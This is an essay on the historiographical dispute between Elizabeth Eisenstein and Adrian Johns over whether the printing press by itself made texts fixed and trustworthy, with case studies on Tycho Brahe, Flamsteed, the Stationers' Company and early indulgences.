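# Eisenstein and Johns on the printing press, and what their dispute means for comparisons with AI

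## Eisenstein's argument that printing changed science and religion (1968–1979)

Before the 1450s Europeans made books by hand. Monks copied them in monastery writing rooms called scriptoria, and from the twelfth century lay booksellers called stationers supplied the universities by dividing a text into pieces and paying a copyist for each. Around 1450 Johann Gutenberg, working in Mainz, began to print from movable metal type. This type consists of separate cast letters that a workman sets into a page, inks, presses onto as many sheets as he needs, and then takes apart for the next page. Chinese craftsmen had printed from carved wooden blocks long before, according to a UCLA course book. Gutenberg's method spread fast in Europe, and Lumen Learning's *The Printing Revolution* puts the number of places known to have had printing in the fifteenth century at 271. Bibliographers call the books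 printed in that first half-century incunabula. Manuscript production kept rising until about 1470 and fell over the next twenty years, according to the web reference *From About 1440-1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased*.

Elizabeth Eisenstein complained in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968) that historians had never worked out the consequences of the move from script to print. She was an American historian of the French Revolution, new to the subject, and the article was a trial run for her two-volume book, *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). In the book's preface, she recalled that when she started looking, she could not find even a sizeable article surveying those consequences. Specialists had written plenty about printers, type and the book trade, but they seldom spelled out what printing had changed elsewhere,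 and other historians seldom read their work. In an abridged version, *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, she suggested that historians overlooked these changes partly because they work with printed matter all day. Schoolchildren similarly trace the early ocean voyages on identical outline maps and forget that the navigators had no uniform world map.

Marshall McLuhan, a Canadian professor of English, partly inspired Eisenstein's work. He had argued in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) that print transformed how Europeans thought. Eisenstein credited him with rousing her curiosity, but thought his "oracular pronouncements" were a poor starting point for a historian. His claim that print had split heart from head, for instance, cannot be tested.

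Eisenstein used "scribal culture" to mean the world of learning in which people copied texts by hand, before printing shops spread in the late fifteenth century. She used "print culture" to mean the changes in learning that followed Gutenberg in the West. Both cultures were literate, so she was not writing about the move from speech to writing.

### What one edition was worth in copying

Eisenstein's first claim in 1968 was that book production jumped with the arrival of print. Historians had tended to picture it rising steadily from the last century of copying through the first century of print. She estimated that a hard-working copyist finished two books in a little under a year, while an average early edition ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. At that rate, one copyist would have needed about 100 years to match the smallest of these editions and about 500 years to match the largest.

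Eisenstein acknowledged that the figures are rough. In a footnote she explained that she had simplified two published estimates: 268 printers in Venice who produced two million volumes between 1481 and 1501, and ten thousand copyists at work around Paris and Orléans during the fifteenth century. Taken at face value, Venice made about 100,000 volumes a year and the French copyists, at two each, about 20,000, so Venice produced five times as much with under three per cent as many producers. But a printer normally ran a shop with typesetters and pressmen, who aren't included in the count, so the gain per worker was much smaller than the gain per printer. The estimate for copyists is even less reliable, since Eisenstein later wrote that for the last fifty years of hand copying "we have no figures at all."

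Prices offer a separate check. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books pointed out in October 1979 that 1,025 copies of Marsilio Ficino's Latin translation of Plato were printed in 1484, and that the whole edition cost about three times as much as one manuscript copy. Each printed copy was thus some 340 times cheaper to make. These multiples may be unreliable, but the argument does not need them to be exact. Even if copyists worked five times faster than Eisenstein supposed, a small edition would still equal twenty years of copying.

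### Six features of print

Having more books does not by itself explain why people thought differently. Eisenstein attributed the change to six features of print, which are set out in the second chapter of the 1979 book, and five of which were already in the article.

Printing disseminated copies widely, which also let a single reader collect texts that had previously been held in different cities. A scholar no longer had to travel to consult them, and could compare authorities instead of spending a career on the glosses to a single book. Not all of the printed texts were sound. Printers issued fifteen editions before 1500 of the writings that readers ascribed to Hermes Trismegistus, a supposed Egyptian sage, and Eisenstein warned that print brought new forms of mystification as well as enlightenment.

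Eisenstein was more interested in how printing standardized pictures, tables and reference works than in how it standardized words. Readers who lived far apart could now look at the same map or diagram at the same time, which she called "a kind of communications revolution in itself" (quoted by the sociologist Frank Elwell in *Elizabeth Eisenstein's Printing Press*).

Reorganization refers to the changes made to a text as a print shop prepared it for publication. Typesetters needed instructions, so somebody had to read the manuscript closely and mark it up. Printers competing for buyers also had good reason to add title pages, running heads, page numbers and indexes. The English *Great Boke of Statutes* of 1530–1533 opened with a chronological table of the laws from 1327 to 1523, which gave many readers their first overview of parliament's history.

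Eisenstein gave data collection its own heading only in 1979. Later compilers could add to a printed reference work. Conrad Gesner's bibliography of 1545, for example, ran to 1,300 pages and listed 12,000 works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. In a passage that Working Library's *Typographical fixity* reproduces, Eisenstein argued that bibliographies, maps and astronomical schemes, once published, stayed available for others to correct and refine.

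Eisenstein thought preservation was possibly the most important of the six features. Manuscripts were lost to damp, fire and theft, and tired copyists introduced errors. Even a famous law could become uncertain. Officials supposedly proclaimed Magna Carta twice a year in every English shire, yet by 1237 people were already confused about which charter they meant. Once print fixed a text, somebody could also own it. In 1469 a Venetian printer obtained the sole right to print and sell a particular book for a fixed term. Such rights led to disputes over piracy, the reprinting of a work without the consent of those who held a recognised claim to it.

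Amplification and reinforcement concern repetition. Each time an author mentions Thermopylae in passing, readers remember Herodotus's story a little better, but they read about the new battle the author is reporting only once. Repetition therefore makes old material more familiar than new and entrenches stereotypes, even though no one intends it.

### Three things "fixity" can mean

Eisenstein used the term "typographical fixity" for print's power to keep a text stable and preserve it, so that later readers can build on it and correct it. She called it "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning." The term covers several properties that need separate evidence, since a text can have one without another.

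- Identical copies: every owner of an edition has the same words in the same places. She conceded ground here from the start. Early methods may not have allowed a standard edition in the modern sense, she wrote, and variants between copies multiplied.
- Survival over time: the text does not disappear. What counts for this is how many copies exist and how widely they have spread, and small differences between them do no harm. The humanist Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of Lucretius's poem *De rerum natura* in 1417. That manuscript has since vanished, and the fate of the copy taken from it stayed uncertain until a printer issued the poem in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600.
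- Errors that people can find and correct across an edition: a printer can publish a list of mistakes, and the list will be of use to scattered owners of the book. Erasmus could do this in the sixteenth century. Jerome, translating the Bible around 400, could not, because each manuscript had mistakes of its own. The copies must be alike enough for the list to apply, but they need not be perfect.

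The same property also spreads mistakes. In 1631 printers produced the Bible now known as the "wicked Bible," which left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and they paid a fine for it. No scribe could have made the same mistake in so many copies at once. Eisenstein thought this supported her case, because printers could circulate a scholar's correction as widely as a typesetter's error.

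Eisenstein's evidence is strongest for her claims that printing helped preserve texts and correct errors in them. Differences between copies of an early edition refute her claim that printing produced identical copies, but they do much less damage to the rest of her argument.

### From the features to science

Eisenstein approached science by asking how Copernicus came to move the earth from the centre of the universe. The historian Thomas Kuhn had written that astronomers received no potentially revolutionary new data until half a century after Copernicus died. Eisenstein answered that Copernicus's lifetime, 1473 to 1543, covered exactly the decades when printing changed what data any reader could get. Instead of commenting on a single ancient authority, a reader who owned several would notice that they disagreed and have a reason to look for something better.

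Eisenstein argued that publication lets each scholar begin where the last one stopped. She observed that sixteenth-century scholars working on planetary tables, maps, chronology and bibliography first reproduced what the ancient Alexandrians had achieved, then surpassed it before the century ended. Leonardo da Vinci, by contrast, contributed almost nothing to the science of his century, in her view, because no printer published his notebooks.

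Printers could distribute corrections the same way they distributed books. They published large numbers of Ptolemaic and medieval world maps that were worse than the hand-drawn charts sailors already had. Eisenstein thought these maps were still useful, because few people had seen the better charts and the confusion in print encouraged efforts to resolve it.

The French historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin held that printing did not speed up the adoption of new theories. Printers mostly reissued old texts, they argued, and Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* of 1543 had no second edition until 1566. Eisenstein replied that the new theories may have come from the old texts, and that the astronomical tables Erasmus Reinhold published in 1551, based on Copernicus, came into wide use. Her answer on the second edition seems fair, since counting reprints of one title misses readers who found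 its contents in other books. But it does not show that those readers accepted a moving earth, because an astronomer could use the tables and ignore the theory.

Eisenstein's case is mostly an argument from fit. The timing suits it, the mechanism is plausible, and rival explanations don't account for the timing. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books judged it "at least probably true" but raised the case of China, where printers had been producing books on a large scale since the tenth century without a scientific revolution of the European kind. He answered that Chinese writing has thousands of characters, which made movable type neither quicker nor cheaper than carved blocks. If he was right, what mattered in Europe was the cheap and rapid production of many different texts, rather than printing in general. Relying on individual cases is also risky, and one of her examples, the Danish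 astronomer Tycho Brahe, became disputed.

### From the features to religion

Eisenstein placed the press at the start of the Reformation's story, whereas most accounts brought it in later, as the carrier of Luther's pamphlets. The first dated printed items are indulgences, the certificates by which the Church remitted punishment for sins. The first known piece of English printing is also an indulgence, which William Caxton issued for an abbot in 1476. Churchmen were therefore already divided before Luther over questions that printing had raised, such as whether it was proper to mass-produce indulgences and whether lay scholars might judge the text of scripture.

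Bibles in vernacular languages sold in every region until the middle of the sixteenth century. The Council of Trent, the Catholic Church's answer to the Reformation, then closed that market to Catholics, while Protestant authorities made Bible reading close to compulsory. Protestants now had a religious reason to learn to read that Catholics lacked, and their printers had customers that Catholic printers had lost. Eisenstein therefore expected literacy to have spread further among Protestants, but she offered this as a hypothesis and had not measured it.

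Print also made religious disputes harder to drop. Earlier generations had redrawn the line between orthodoxy and heresy many times. After 1500, condemnations and excommunications stayed on record in printed copies that both sides could buy, so neither side could quietly let them lapse.

Elwell reports that near the end of the 1979 book, Eisenstein herself contrasted how print helped astronomers build on one another's work with how it helped divide theologians. The most likely explanation is in her remark that scholars turned from variant versions of God's words to the uniformity of His works. Astronomers could check a printed claim against the sky, while students of the Bible who hoped to recover a pure text kept finding more variants to argue about. Print keeps a position available, and whether people then correct it or defend it more stubbornly depends on whether they share a way of settling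 who is right.

Eisenstein's arguments about science and religion connect through where books were printed. Galileo's *Dialogue* stayed on the Catholic Church's Index of forbidden books for 192 years, while Dutch presses printed Galileo and Descartes. Eisenstein added that popular English almanacs generally adopted the Copernican system, while French ones showed no trace of it. She took this comparison from two secondary accounts and warned that it might not hold up under closer study.

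### Whether this is determinism

Technological determinism is the view that a technology produces its social effects by its own nature, regardless of what people and institutions do with it. Eisenstein expected to be accused of this and responded in her preface. She stressed that her title describes the press as an agent of change, not the agent. She would have preferred to name the early printer in the title, but chose the press because it made cataloguing simpler. She studied how print affected people who could already read, chiefly Latin-reading scholars in a few parts of western Europe, and left out Asia, eastern Europe, the Near East and the Americas. She also admitted that she had worked from specialist studies rather than archives, and that some of her authorities were probably out of date.

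She added that disclaimers in a preface convince only if the bulk of the book bears them out. Her account of religion does support hers. Much the same technology had different results in Catholic and Protestant lands because councils and princes made different rules for it. Elwell also cites a late passage in which Eisenstein allows that another culture might have used the press for other ends or suppressed it altogether, which is inconsistent with a belief that technology determines its own consequences.

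Eisenstein's claims about preservation are more open to criticism. She wrote in 1968 that exact knowledge of what earlier scholars had done "must have been impossible before printing," and that permanence itself seemed to have brought progressive change. She did not qualify these claims according to who ran the press, who read the proofs, or why a buyer should have believed the result. She knew a great deal about learned printers and admired them, but in these passages she treated fixity as an automatic result of printing.

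### Grafton's objection

Anthony Grafton, a historian of Renaissance scholarship, reviewed the book in 1980. From the passages in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, a page of reading notes, he seems to have found it exciting but also to have been uneasy about it. He thought many of Eisenstein's errors and exaggerations came directly from her aims and methods, including her reliance on other historians' research. His most damaging point was that she "minimizes the extent to which any text could circulate in stable form" before there were machines to reproduce it. Scholars had been able to build large and varied libraries of manuscripts. Publication had not changed much for authors either. A fifteenth-century writer prepared a fair copy, the *archetypum*, and gave it to a scribe or a printer. In either case, the work counted as published on the day he first let others reproduce it.

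The large libraries are the main difficulty for Eisenstein's account of Copernicus, which assumes that scholars rarely read many books side by side before print. She acknowledged that ancient Alexandria, some monasteries and certain university towns had supported sophisticated bookish cultures, but argued that such centres were exceptional and did not last. When another critic reminded her that lay stationers had begun to take over from monastic scribes three centuries before Gutenberg, she accepted the correction, but replied that the orderly arrangements of the thirteenth century had become blurred by the late fourteenth. This may well be right, but it is a claim about degree, and she had said herself that scribal production is hard to quantify.

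Grafton's point about the *archetypum* weakens her argument less, because she is mainly concerned with what happened to a text after it left the author, when scribes and printers did very different things with it. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books defended her use of secondary sources, arguing that no one could write a synthesis on this scale any other way. But he wished for clearer signs that she had handled early books, and he was worried to find the same Latin misprint five times in her discussion of the preface to Copernicus. The *Chronological Bio-bibliography of Elizabeth Eisenstein* quotes Grafton as saying that no one did more to shape the history of the book as a field.

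Eisenstein's argument about errata also holds even if many manuscripts were stable. A careful scriptorium could produce faithful copies for decades, but a scholar who then found a mistake in one of them had no edition to correct. A list of errors by page and line would have been useless to the owners of the other copies.

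## Johns's argument that people had to make print trustworthy (1998)

Adrian Johns, a historian of science, answered Eisenstein in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argued that fixity comes from people's work rather than from the press itself. Printers, booksellers, authors, readers and regulators had to make texts stable and persuade people that they were, and they often failed. In a phrase that Williams quotes in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (2004), the power to preserve texts belongs to "printing put to use in particular ways."

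Johns thought Eisenstein had listed print's effects on texts without asking how print came to have them, and that her print culture therefore belonged to no particular place or time. *For the Maker of the Stars* (From the Hands of Quacks, 2010), an essay on how early readers received print, highlights Johns's description of fixity as "transitive" rather than inherent. He meant that a book is fixed only so far as people recognise it as fixed and act accordingly.

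This is an odd use of the word, since whether two copies have the same words does not depend on anyone's opinion. It makes more sense as a claim about what Johns called credit, the trust readers give a book, which is earned through people, reputations and rules. A buyer with one copy cannot tell whether the other copies match it, or whether the author would stand by any of them.

### How a reader in London came to trust a book

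A Londoner who picked up a new book of natural philosophy (the study of nature that preceded modern science) in the 1660s would have seen an author's name on the title page. But on Johns's account, as the historian Blair Worden explains in *Pens and Heads*, the reader could not know whether that author would have accepted responsibility for the contents.

Readers could start to judge whether to trust a book by who had made and sold it. In *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books* (1998), Johns says that early printers were craftsmen who did not feel bound to reproduce an author's copy letter by letter. They interpreted it for readers, and the master printer's reputation depended on the result. An author who wanted control over the words had to go to the printing house and watch. Even an ambitious book could come out uneven. The Austin Chronicle's review of *The Nature of the Book* repeats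 Johns's example of Shakespeare's First Folio, which has inconsistent spelling, wrong page numbers and no two copies alike.

A reader could also ask who had the right to print the work. The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register in which members entered the titles they claimed, and its officers settled disputes between members. An entry meant that a known member of the trade had put his name to the claim and could lose standing over it, though it did not vouch for the book's contents. Members also abused the system by entering a title to block somebody else's edition, and From the Hands of Quacks names Peter Cole as the most notorious of them. Holders of royal patents, which gave exclusive rights to print certain works, disputed the Company's authority. Printers generally welcomed government licensing because it kept the trade stable. When England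 dropped licensing in 1695, there was an outcry, and copyright eventually replaced it.

Piracy threatened efforts to make print trustworthy. In *Printing practice done by the book* (2000), a review for Times Higher Education, the librarian Christopher Phipps notes that Johns traced a range of practices that people called piratical, from outright reprinting to abridgement, translation and plagiarism. Authors who complained of piracy nearly always complained of a corrupted text too. In 1610 Galileo published *Sidereus Nuncius*, his first report of his telescope observations, in Venice. An unauthorised edition with hasty copies of his moon drawings appeared in Frankfurt the same year. The drawings were much of his evidence, so readers of the Frankfurt edition had weaker grounds for believing him.

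Piracy also limits Eisenstein's argument about errata. Pirates set the type again and made new mistakes, so the author's list of corrections did not match the pirated edition. Her argument holds within an edition, but a popular work might soon exist in several editions, some outside the author's control.

Natural philosophers constantly accused one another of plagiarism. Robert Hooke accused Isaac Newton, the astronomer John Flamsteed accused Hooke, and almost everyone accused the mathematician John Wallis. Their usual word for it was "usurpation," according to Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of reading notes. Robert Boyle described his experiments in great detail so that people who had not been present could judge them, but this also made his work easier to steal. Staying out of print did not protect an author either, because someone else might publish the work first.

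The Royal Society, which a group of experimenters founded in London in 1660, borrowed its remedy from the book trade. Its fellows kept a register, modelled on the Stationers', of who had discovered what, and when. If an author presented a book, the Society asked one or more fellows to "peruse" it, which meant reading it, summarising or translating it, and reporting to a later meeting. The Society might then enter the book's contribution in the register. Its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, published the *Philosophical Transactions*, a periodical that gave authors a quicker and safer route into print. In a passage that kfitz reproduces in *The Royal Society and the Profession of Knowledge*, Johns explained that the rules of such a periodical could limit what printers and booksellers were able to do to a text.

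Most fellows never read most of the books. They relied on the judgment of the perusers, whom they knew as gentlemen with reputations to lose. This illustrates what Johns meant by credit, since the fellows' confidence rested on people and procedures and hardly at all on the properties of type.

### Tycho Brahe as reader and as author

Both historians used the example of Tycho Brahe (1546–1601), a Danish nobleman and the greatest astronomical observer before the telescope. Eisenstein focused on what he read. Like Copernicus in her account, the young Tycho could compare printed sources. He had the old Alfonsine tables of planetary positions and Reinhold's newer ones, and he could check both against the sky. Neither set was consistently more accurate, so he had good reason to collect new observations.

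Johns was interested in how Tycho published. By 1584 Tycho had a press running at Uraniborg, his castle and observatory on the island of Hven, and could print what he liked, when he liked, for whomever he chose. The University of Cambridge's *Tycho Brahe's Books* describes the operation as entirely non-commercial. Tycho printed large runs, but in his lifetime he distributed only a few copies, as gifts to princes, nobles and fellow scholars, some lavishly bound with hand-coloured pictures. He gave away other works in manuscript. When a paper shortage delayed his books, he built a paper mill.

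Tycho's illustrated account of his instruments, the *Astronomiae instauratae mechanica*, came out in 1598, after he had left Denmark. Hemenway (2009) puts the printing at fewer than 100 copies. Recipients at courts and universities knew who had sent the book and what courtesy required of them in return. Johns argues that Tycho needed a private press, a mill and a network of patrons to secure his text and his standing in this way. He would not have needed them if printing alone were enough to fix a text.

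The two readings are compatible. Tycho learned from the printed tables because they conflicted, and he didn't have to trust either one. Eisenstein's account of him as a reader is therefore consistent with most of what Johns says about unreliable books. But it doesn't explain how other people came to trust Tycho's own results, and Johns has the better account of that.

Johns's inference from the private press is weaker than it looks, though, because a rich nobleman might have wanted handsome gift books whether or not the commercial trade was safe. The first trade edition of the *Mechanica* appeared in 1602, after Tycho's death, and its printer worked mostly from the original woodblocks and plates. Tycho's pictures reached ordinary buyers mostly unharmed without his supervision, but only because somebody had kept the blocks and plates.

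### Flamsteed, Newton and Halley

Flamsteed, England's first Astronomer Royal, looked to Tycho as a model but had no press of his own. He took office in 1675 and by 1700 had published none of his observations. Newton needed them to revise his theory of the moon's motion, and nobody else could supply them. According to King's College London's *John Flamsteed*, Newton and Edmond Halley held that a state official ought to publish his data for the public good. Flamsteed had used his own money to buy his instruments and hire people to do the calculations, and he thought he was entitled to refine the results before publishing them.

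In 1704 Flamsteed wrote a plan for the *Historia Coelestis* and circulated it among friends. Somebody read it aloud at the Royal Society, which he had not intended. Newton then led a deputation to Prince George, the queen's husband, who agreed to pay for the printing and put Newton in charge of a committee to supervise it. Flamsteed gave the committee his observation records and a sealed copy of his incomplete star catalogue. After the prince died, Flamsteed decided that the committee had lost its authority and stopped cooperating. Halley finished the edition without him. He altered Flamsteed's descriptions of stars, added more stars, and wrote an unsigned preface attacking him. The book came out in 1712 in an edition of 400 copies.

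A new king and a friendlier government let Flamsteed recover 300 unsold copies in 1715. The following April he went up the hill at Greenwich and burned the parts he objected to. Linda Hall Library's *New Acquisition* puts the total at 13,500 sheets, or 45 from each copy. His widow and two former assistants published the version he wanted in 1725, six years after his death.

Phipps thought that this quarrel summed up Johns's thesis better than anything else in the book. The 1712 edition contained a catalogue that was published under Flamsteed's name but that Flamsteed regarded as false. The Royal Society had devised procedures to protect authors, but its leading members used their influence to overrule him. Readers who could not measure the stars themselves had to decide which of the two catalogues to believe from what they knew of the men behind them.

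But the quarrel also supports Eisenstein. Flamsteed kept a few sets of the condemned pages for friends, and he and his assistant Joseph Crosthwait marked the mistakes in one of them. They crossed out columns that Halley had added and struck through individual figures. The same corrections would have applied to every other copy of the edition, which is what Eisenstein said print made possible. Flamsteed had reason to burn the sheets because copies left in circulation would go on misleading people, and about sixty still survive. The corrections were not perfect either. Crosthwait wrote "falsum est" (this is false) beside a note of Halley's on the constellation Coma Berenices, but Halley had described Ptolemy's view correctly and was wrong only about a later star atlas.

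### The quarrel over who invented printing

Johns also argued that people put together the idea of a "printing revolution" while fighting over who had invented the craft and who owned it. The sparse records made it easy to invent stories about printing's origins. No book bore Gutenberg's name. By Johns's count, only 27 documents from the period are known to have mentioned a Gutenberg, and just one of the twelve that survive concerns printing. In a patriotic history from 1588, Adriaen de Jonghe credited Laurens Coster of Haarlem instead and accused Johann Fust, Gutenberg's financier, of stealing Coster's secret. Other writers confused Fust with Faust, the magician who sold his soul to the devil.

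In seventeenth-century England these stories had legal consequences. William Prynne, a lawyer and pamphleteer, accepted Coster as the inventor and wrote that William Caxton had brought the craft to Westminster. In this version, printing had always been a common trade, and the king had no special right over it. Richard Atkyns, who claimed a royal patent on law books, replied that the king had paid agents to bribe a workman, Frederick Corsellis, to leave Haarlem and set up a press at Oxford. If the Crown had bought the art of printing, it owned the art and could grant patents like his.

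Atkyns's evidence was a manuscript at Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen. Antiquarians searched for it without success, yet the story of Corsellis gained acceptance, and in 1674 a Corsellis was buried under a headstone praising his supposed ancestor. Readers had little to judge by except each historian's character. Disputes in the book trade shaped accounts of printing's history, and writers then used those accounts to argue about who should control the trade.

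Johns makes a good case that owners and would-be owners of printing rights influenced the story that later historians inherited, but this does not make the story false. In 1620, more than forty years before Atkyns wrote, Francis Bacon had already listed printing with gunpowder and the compass as inventions that changed the world, so the idea cannot have begun with the English quarrel over patents.

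### How far the evidence reaches

To show that print was no more stable than manuscript, Johns would have to compare printed books with manuscripts of similar works and count the differences. A long list of unreliable printed books is not enough. Reviewers disagree about what he believed. Worden understood him to say that books gave readers as many problems as manuscripts had until at least the nineteenth century, while Kirkus Reviews reported that he conceded print had some stability. Johns himself wrote that printing had made possible "unprecedented progress in knowledge."

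Johns's best answer is that a text's stability is different from its credibility. Print put strangers between an author and his readers, and some philosophers preferred to circulate manuscripts among people they knew. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about trust, but it doesn't answer Eisenstein's claim about the survival of texts. By about 1525, on Johns's own figures, pirates were printing Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of his authorised printers. Their copies made it almost impossible for the translation to be lost, even though they made its exact wording less certain.

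Readers may have trusted print earlier than Johns's account suggests. Thony C., who commented on the essay at From the Hands of Quacks, agreed with Johns's criticism of fixity but thought that readers had trusted print fairly early despite its failings, and that historians ought to explain why. If so, the Royal Society's register and the copyright laws came too late to explain that trust.

Johns's evidence is also mostly English, as Phipps pointed out, and mainly from London. Johns can point to Luther, Galileo and Tycho as signs that the problem existed elsewhere. The University of Cambridge's *Early Modern Books* adds that although certain printers in Venice and Nuremberg took a special interest in scientific works, profit did not always favour high standards there either. His stronger reply is that his thesis predicts local differences. Where there was no Stationers' Company, authors had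 to establish credibility by other means. Galileo relied on an ally at the papal court, Giovanni Ciampoli, to secure a friendly reading of his *Dialogue*, and when Ciampoli fell from favour, Pope Urban VIII took offence at its wit. This reply justifies studying one city closely, but not assuming that readers in Venice or Amsterdam were as suspicious as those in London.

Worden also complained that Eisenstein argued for standardisation and certainty "less insistently than Johns's criticisms might suggest." He was right. She had acknowledged from the start that variants between copies multiplied, so Johns was not correcting her when he found more of them. Johns could fairly answer that she was conceding a point about how uniform the copies were, while he was asking who made them uniform and why anyone believed they were. Worden admired the learning in *The Nature of the Book* but doubted that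 it had one coherent thesis, and suggested reading it as a collection of varied essays. The case studies do vary in what they prove. Those on the Stationers and the Royal Society show people producing trust by methods that a historian can describe, whereas the one on Tycho's private press shows only that one wealthy author preferred not to depend on the trade.

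## The 2002 exchange and the evidence gathered since

In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* ran a forum in which Eisenstein and Johns answered each other. Grafton wrote a three-page introduction, "How Revolutionary Was the Print Revolution?" He recommended the exchange as a chance to "watch major historians of different generations and formations at work" (quoted in Williams).

In *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited*, Eisenstein (2002) accepted that the subject was no longer neglected, but she thought some scholars, Johns above all, were now treating the move from script to print as inconsequential. She found his book impressive in many respects and thought they agreed more than some reviewers had suggested. Her main complaint was about his handling of dates; she wrote that he "thinks nothing of jumping over hundreds of years."

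She meant the four centuries between the opening of printing shops across Europe and the industrialisation of printing. Pressmen worked their presses by hand until the nineteenth century, when steam-powered machines raised output enormously. Eisenstein argued that a historian who treats the opening of the shops and industrialisation as a single change alters the printing revolution "beyond all recognition." The charge matters because, if print became dependable only in the age of steam, the fifteenth century had much less of a revolution for her to explain.

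Johns (2002), in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*, agreed that the beginning of print culture was among the most important episodes in Western history. He said he had meant to supplement Eisenstein's book, not replace it. This is much milder than *The Nature of the Book*, where he had written that "Eisenstein's print culture does not exist." The two statements are consistent if he meant that print mattered enormously but brought no ready-made culture with it. He still thought her approach had faults that would be hard for her to fix from within. Historians had learned a lot since 1979 about readers and reading, and he thought her account was hard to reconcile with it. He described his own work as something of a draft manifesto.

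Eisenstein closed the forum with a *Reply* (2002) of three pages.

### Which objections hold

Eisenstein was wrong to charge that Johns treated the shift to print as inconsequential. Johns said plainly that it was not inconsequential, although his wording in 1998 had left him open to the charge.

Eisenstein's objection about dates is better, but it misses Johns's main argument. Most of his evidence comes from seventeenth-century London, where printers used much the same kind of hand press as Gutenberg. If the press by itself made texts trustworthy, it should have done so in the two hundred years before then. Readers' doubts in the 1660s are therefore fair evidence against a claim about what the press does by nature, whatever happened later with steam presses, but they are poor evidence about the 1470s, when scholars could suddenly buy books they had previously had to travel to see. The bibliographer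 Paul Needham had made a similar criticism of Eisenstein's own book in a 1980 review, accusing her of "an unconcern for exact chronology."

When Eisenstein and Johns debated whether print's effects should be attributed to the press or to the people who used it, they were partly talking about different effects. Eisenstein wrote in the forum that historians have to reckon with the consequences of a major transformation whether or not they pay attention to them. This is plainly right about the survival of texts, but not about trust, which consists of what readers think and do. Their positions in 2002 did not require Eisenstein to concede anything about survival or Johns to concede anything about trust.

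The dispute over places is harder to settle from the two books, because Eisenstein covered only parts of western Europe and Johns drew mostly on London. A fair test would look at what happened when different societies took up similar equipment. Some of that work appears in *Agent of Change* (2007), an essay collection edited by Sabrina Alcorn Baron, Eric Lindquist and Eleanor Shevlin to mark the twenty-fifth anniversary of Eisenstein's book. Its contributors wrote about woodblock and movable type in China and Europe, printing in sixteenth-century Spanish America, and the press in the Arab world. An obituary of Eisenstein on History News Network quoted Baron as saying that without Eisenstein, people would not think about print as they do, "whether you agree with her conclusions or not."

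Eisenstein added an essay on the controversies to the 2005 edition of her abridged book and reaffirmed that printing had brought about a communications revolution.

### Variation between copies

David McKitterick, librarian of Trinity College, Cambridge, was better placed than either Eisenstein or Johns to say how uniform early printed books were, because he knew the surviving copies exceptionally well. His book *Print, Manuscript and the Search for Order, 1450–1830* (2003), based on lectures he gave at Oxford in 2000, documents in detail how printing introduced variation where readers might expect uniformity.

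Some of this variation came from ordinary workshop practice. If a printer noticed a mistake partway through a run, he could stop the press, change the type and carry on. Paper was expensive, so he usually kept the sheets he had already printed. Binders then made up copies from a mixture of corrected and uncorrected sheets, so two buyers of the same edition might unknowingly own different texts.

McKitterick called printing "an exercise in communal responsibility." Standard texts, on his account, were a cultural achievement to which the press contributed only one part. He also argued that people's understanding of print has its own history, and that this history shaped printed books as much as the machine did. He divided it into four periods:

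- In the fifteenth century people marvelled at the press and experimented with what it could do.
- In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries they worried that it multiplied errors and produced more books than anyone could read. Compilers responded with huge "universal libraries" meant to bring the flood under control.
- In the eighteenth century antiquarians wrote histories of the press, printers experimented again, and writers argued over what an author was.
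- By the middle of the nineteenth century people were fascinated once more, this time by the speed and social effects of industrial printing.

McKitterick thought that the effects people now associate with Gutenberg developed fully only through this long sequence. This answers Johns on dates better than anything in the forum did. A historian can follow uniformity from the 1450s to the steam press without confusing the two if he describes the steps between them.

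Although uniformity took centuries, print made books abundant nearly from the start. James G. Clark, in *Introduction*, part of a 2025 roundtable on the end of print, argues that the first printed books looked the same as the old ones and that only the pace and scale of output were new. In his account, readers took to them quickly because nothing about their appearance suggested that they might transform a culture. Eisenstein's argument that Copernicus could compare many sources requires abundance and only a modest degree of uniformity, so McKitterick's findings don't undermine most of it. Those findings also don't fill the gap in Johns's evidence, since variants between printed copies don't show how much manuscripts varied.

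Other effects may have arrived in between. *Introduction for Networking Print in Shakespeare's England* describes the first large-scale network analysis of English printing, which traces connections in the trade from its origins through the eighteenth century. Many small communities joined fairly abruptly into one large network at the end of the sixteenth century, more than a hundred years after Caxton set up his press at Westminster. If ideas spread through such connections, England got some of the benefits of the press long after it got the press itself. However, a network can appear to join up simply because more of its later books survive.

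Johns (2006) reviewed McKitterick's book as an ally, and agreed that the history of how people understood print had shaped the printed book. He wrote that it was by then no longer startling to argue that print does not by itself guarantee stable texts. Since the mid-1990s, historians had revised their accounts of print's role in the American and French Revolutions, the republic of letters and the reading of popular science. They treated uniformity, quantity and easy access as things people had achieved, whereas Eisenstein had taken them as her starting point.

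He was also frustrated that McKitterick's analysis kept stopping just before it reached politics, religion or science. McKitterick dismissed Steven Shapin, a leading historian of experiment, as "extreme" without giving a reason, although McKitterick's own account relied heavily on the idea of experiment. Johns concluded that historians still needed a revisionist synthesis to rival Eisenstein's, and that until somebody wrote one, many of them would fall back on intuitive ideas about the printing revolution. This is a large concession from her best-known critic. Eisenstein had tried to explain what printing did to astronomy, scripture and scholarship together. Her critics had shown that she took too much for granted, but eight years after *The Nature of the Book* they had not produced an account of the same breadth.

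### Forms and indulgences

The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass defended Eisenstein, though he reported that most scholars in the field believed Johns had finally discredited her thesis. He thought its central claim, that printing had revolutionary effects, was even stronger than she had supposed. In his view, both sides had wrongly equated printing with the printing of books. Printers produced sheets of paper, many of which never became part of a book.

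His main example is the indulgence, which printers produced as a form with blank spaces for a clerk to write the buyer's name and the date. Gutenberg broke off work on his Bible to print 2,000 of them in 1454–55. Jodocus Pflanzmann of Augsburg printed 20,000 certificates of confession in 1480, four to a sheet. In 1499–1500 Johann Luschner printed 142,950 indulgences for the monastery at Montserrat. That equals the number of copies in about 143 of the largest editions in Eisenstein's estimate, although a book might take dozens of sheets and an indulgence needed at most one. The work paid so well that printers competed fiercely for it, and one set up a second shop in Toledo to do it.

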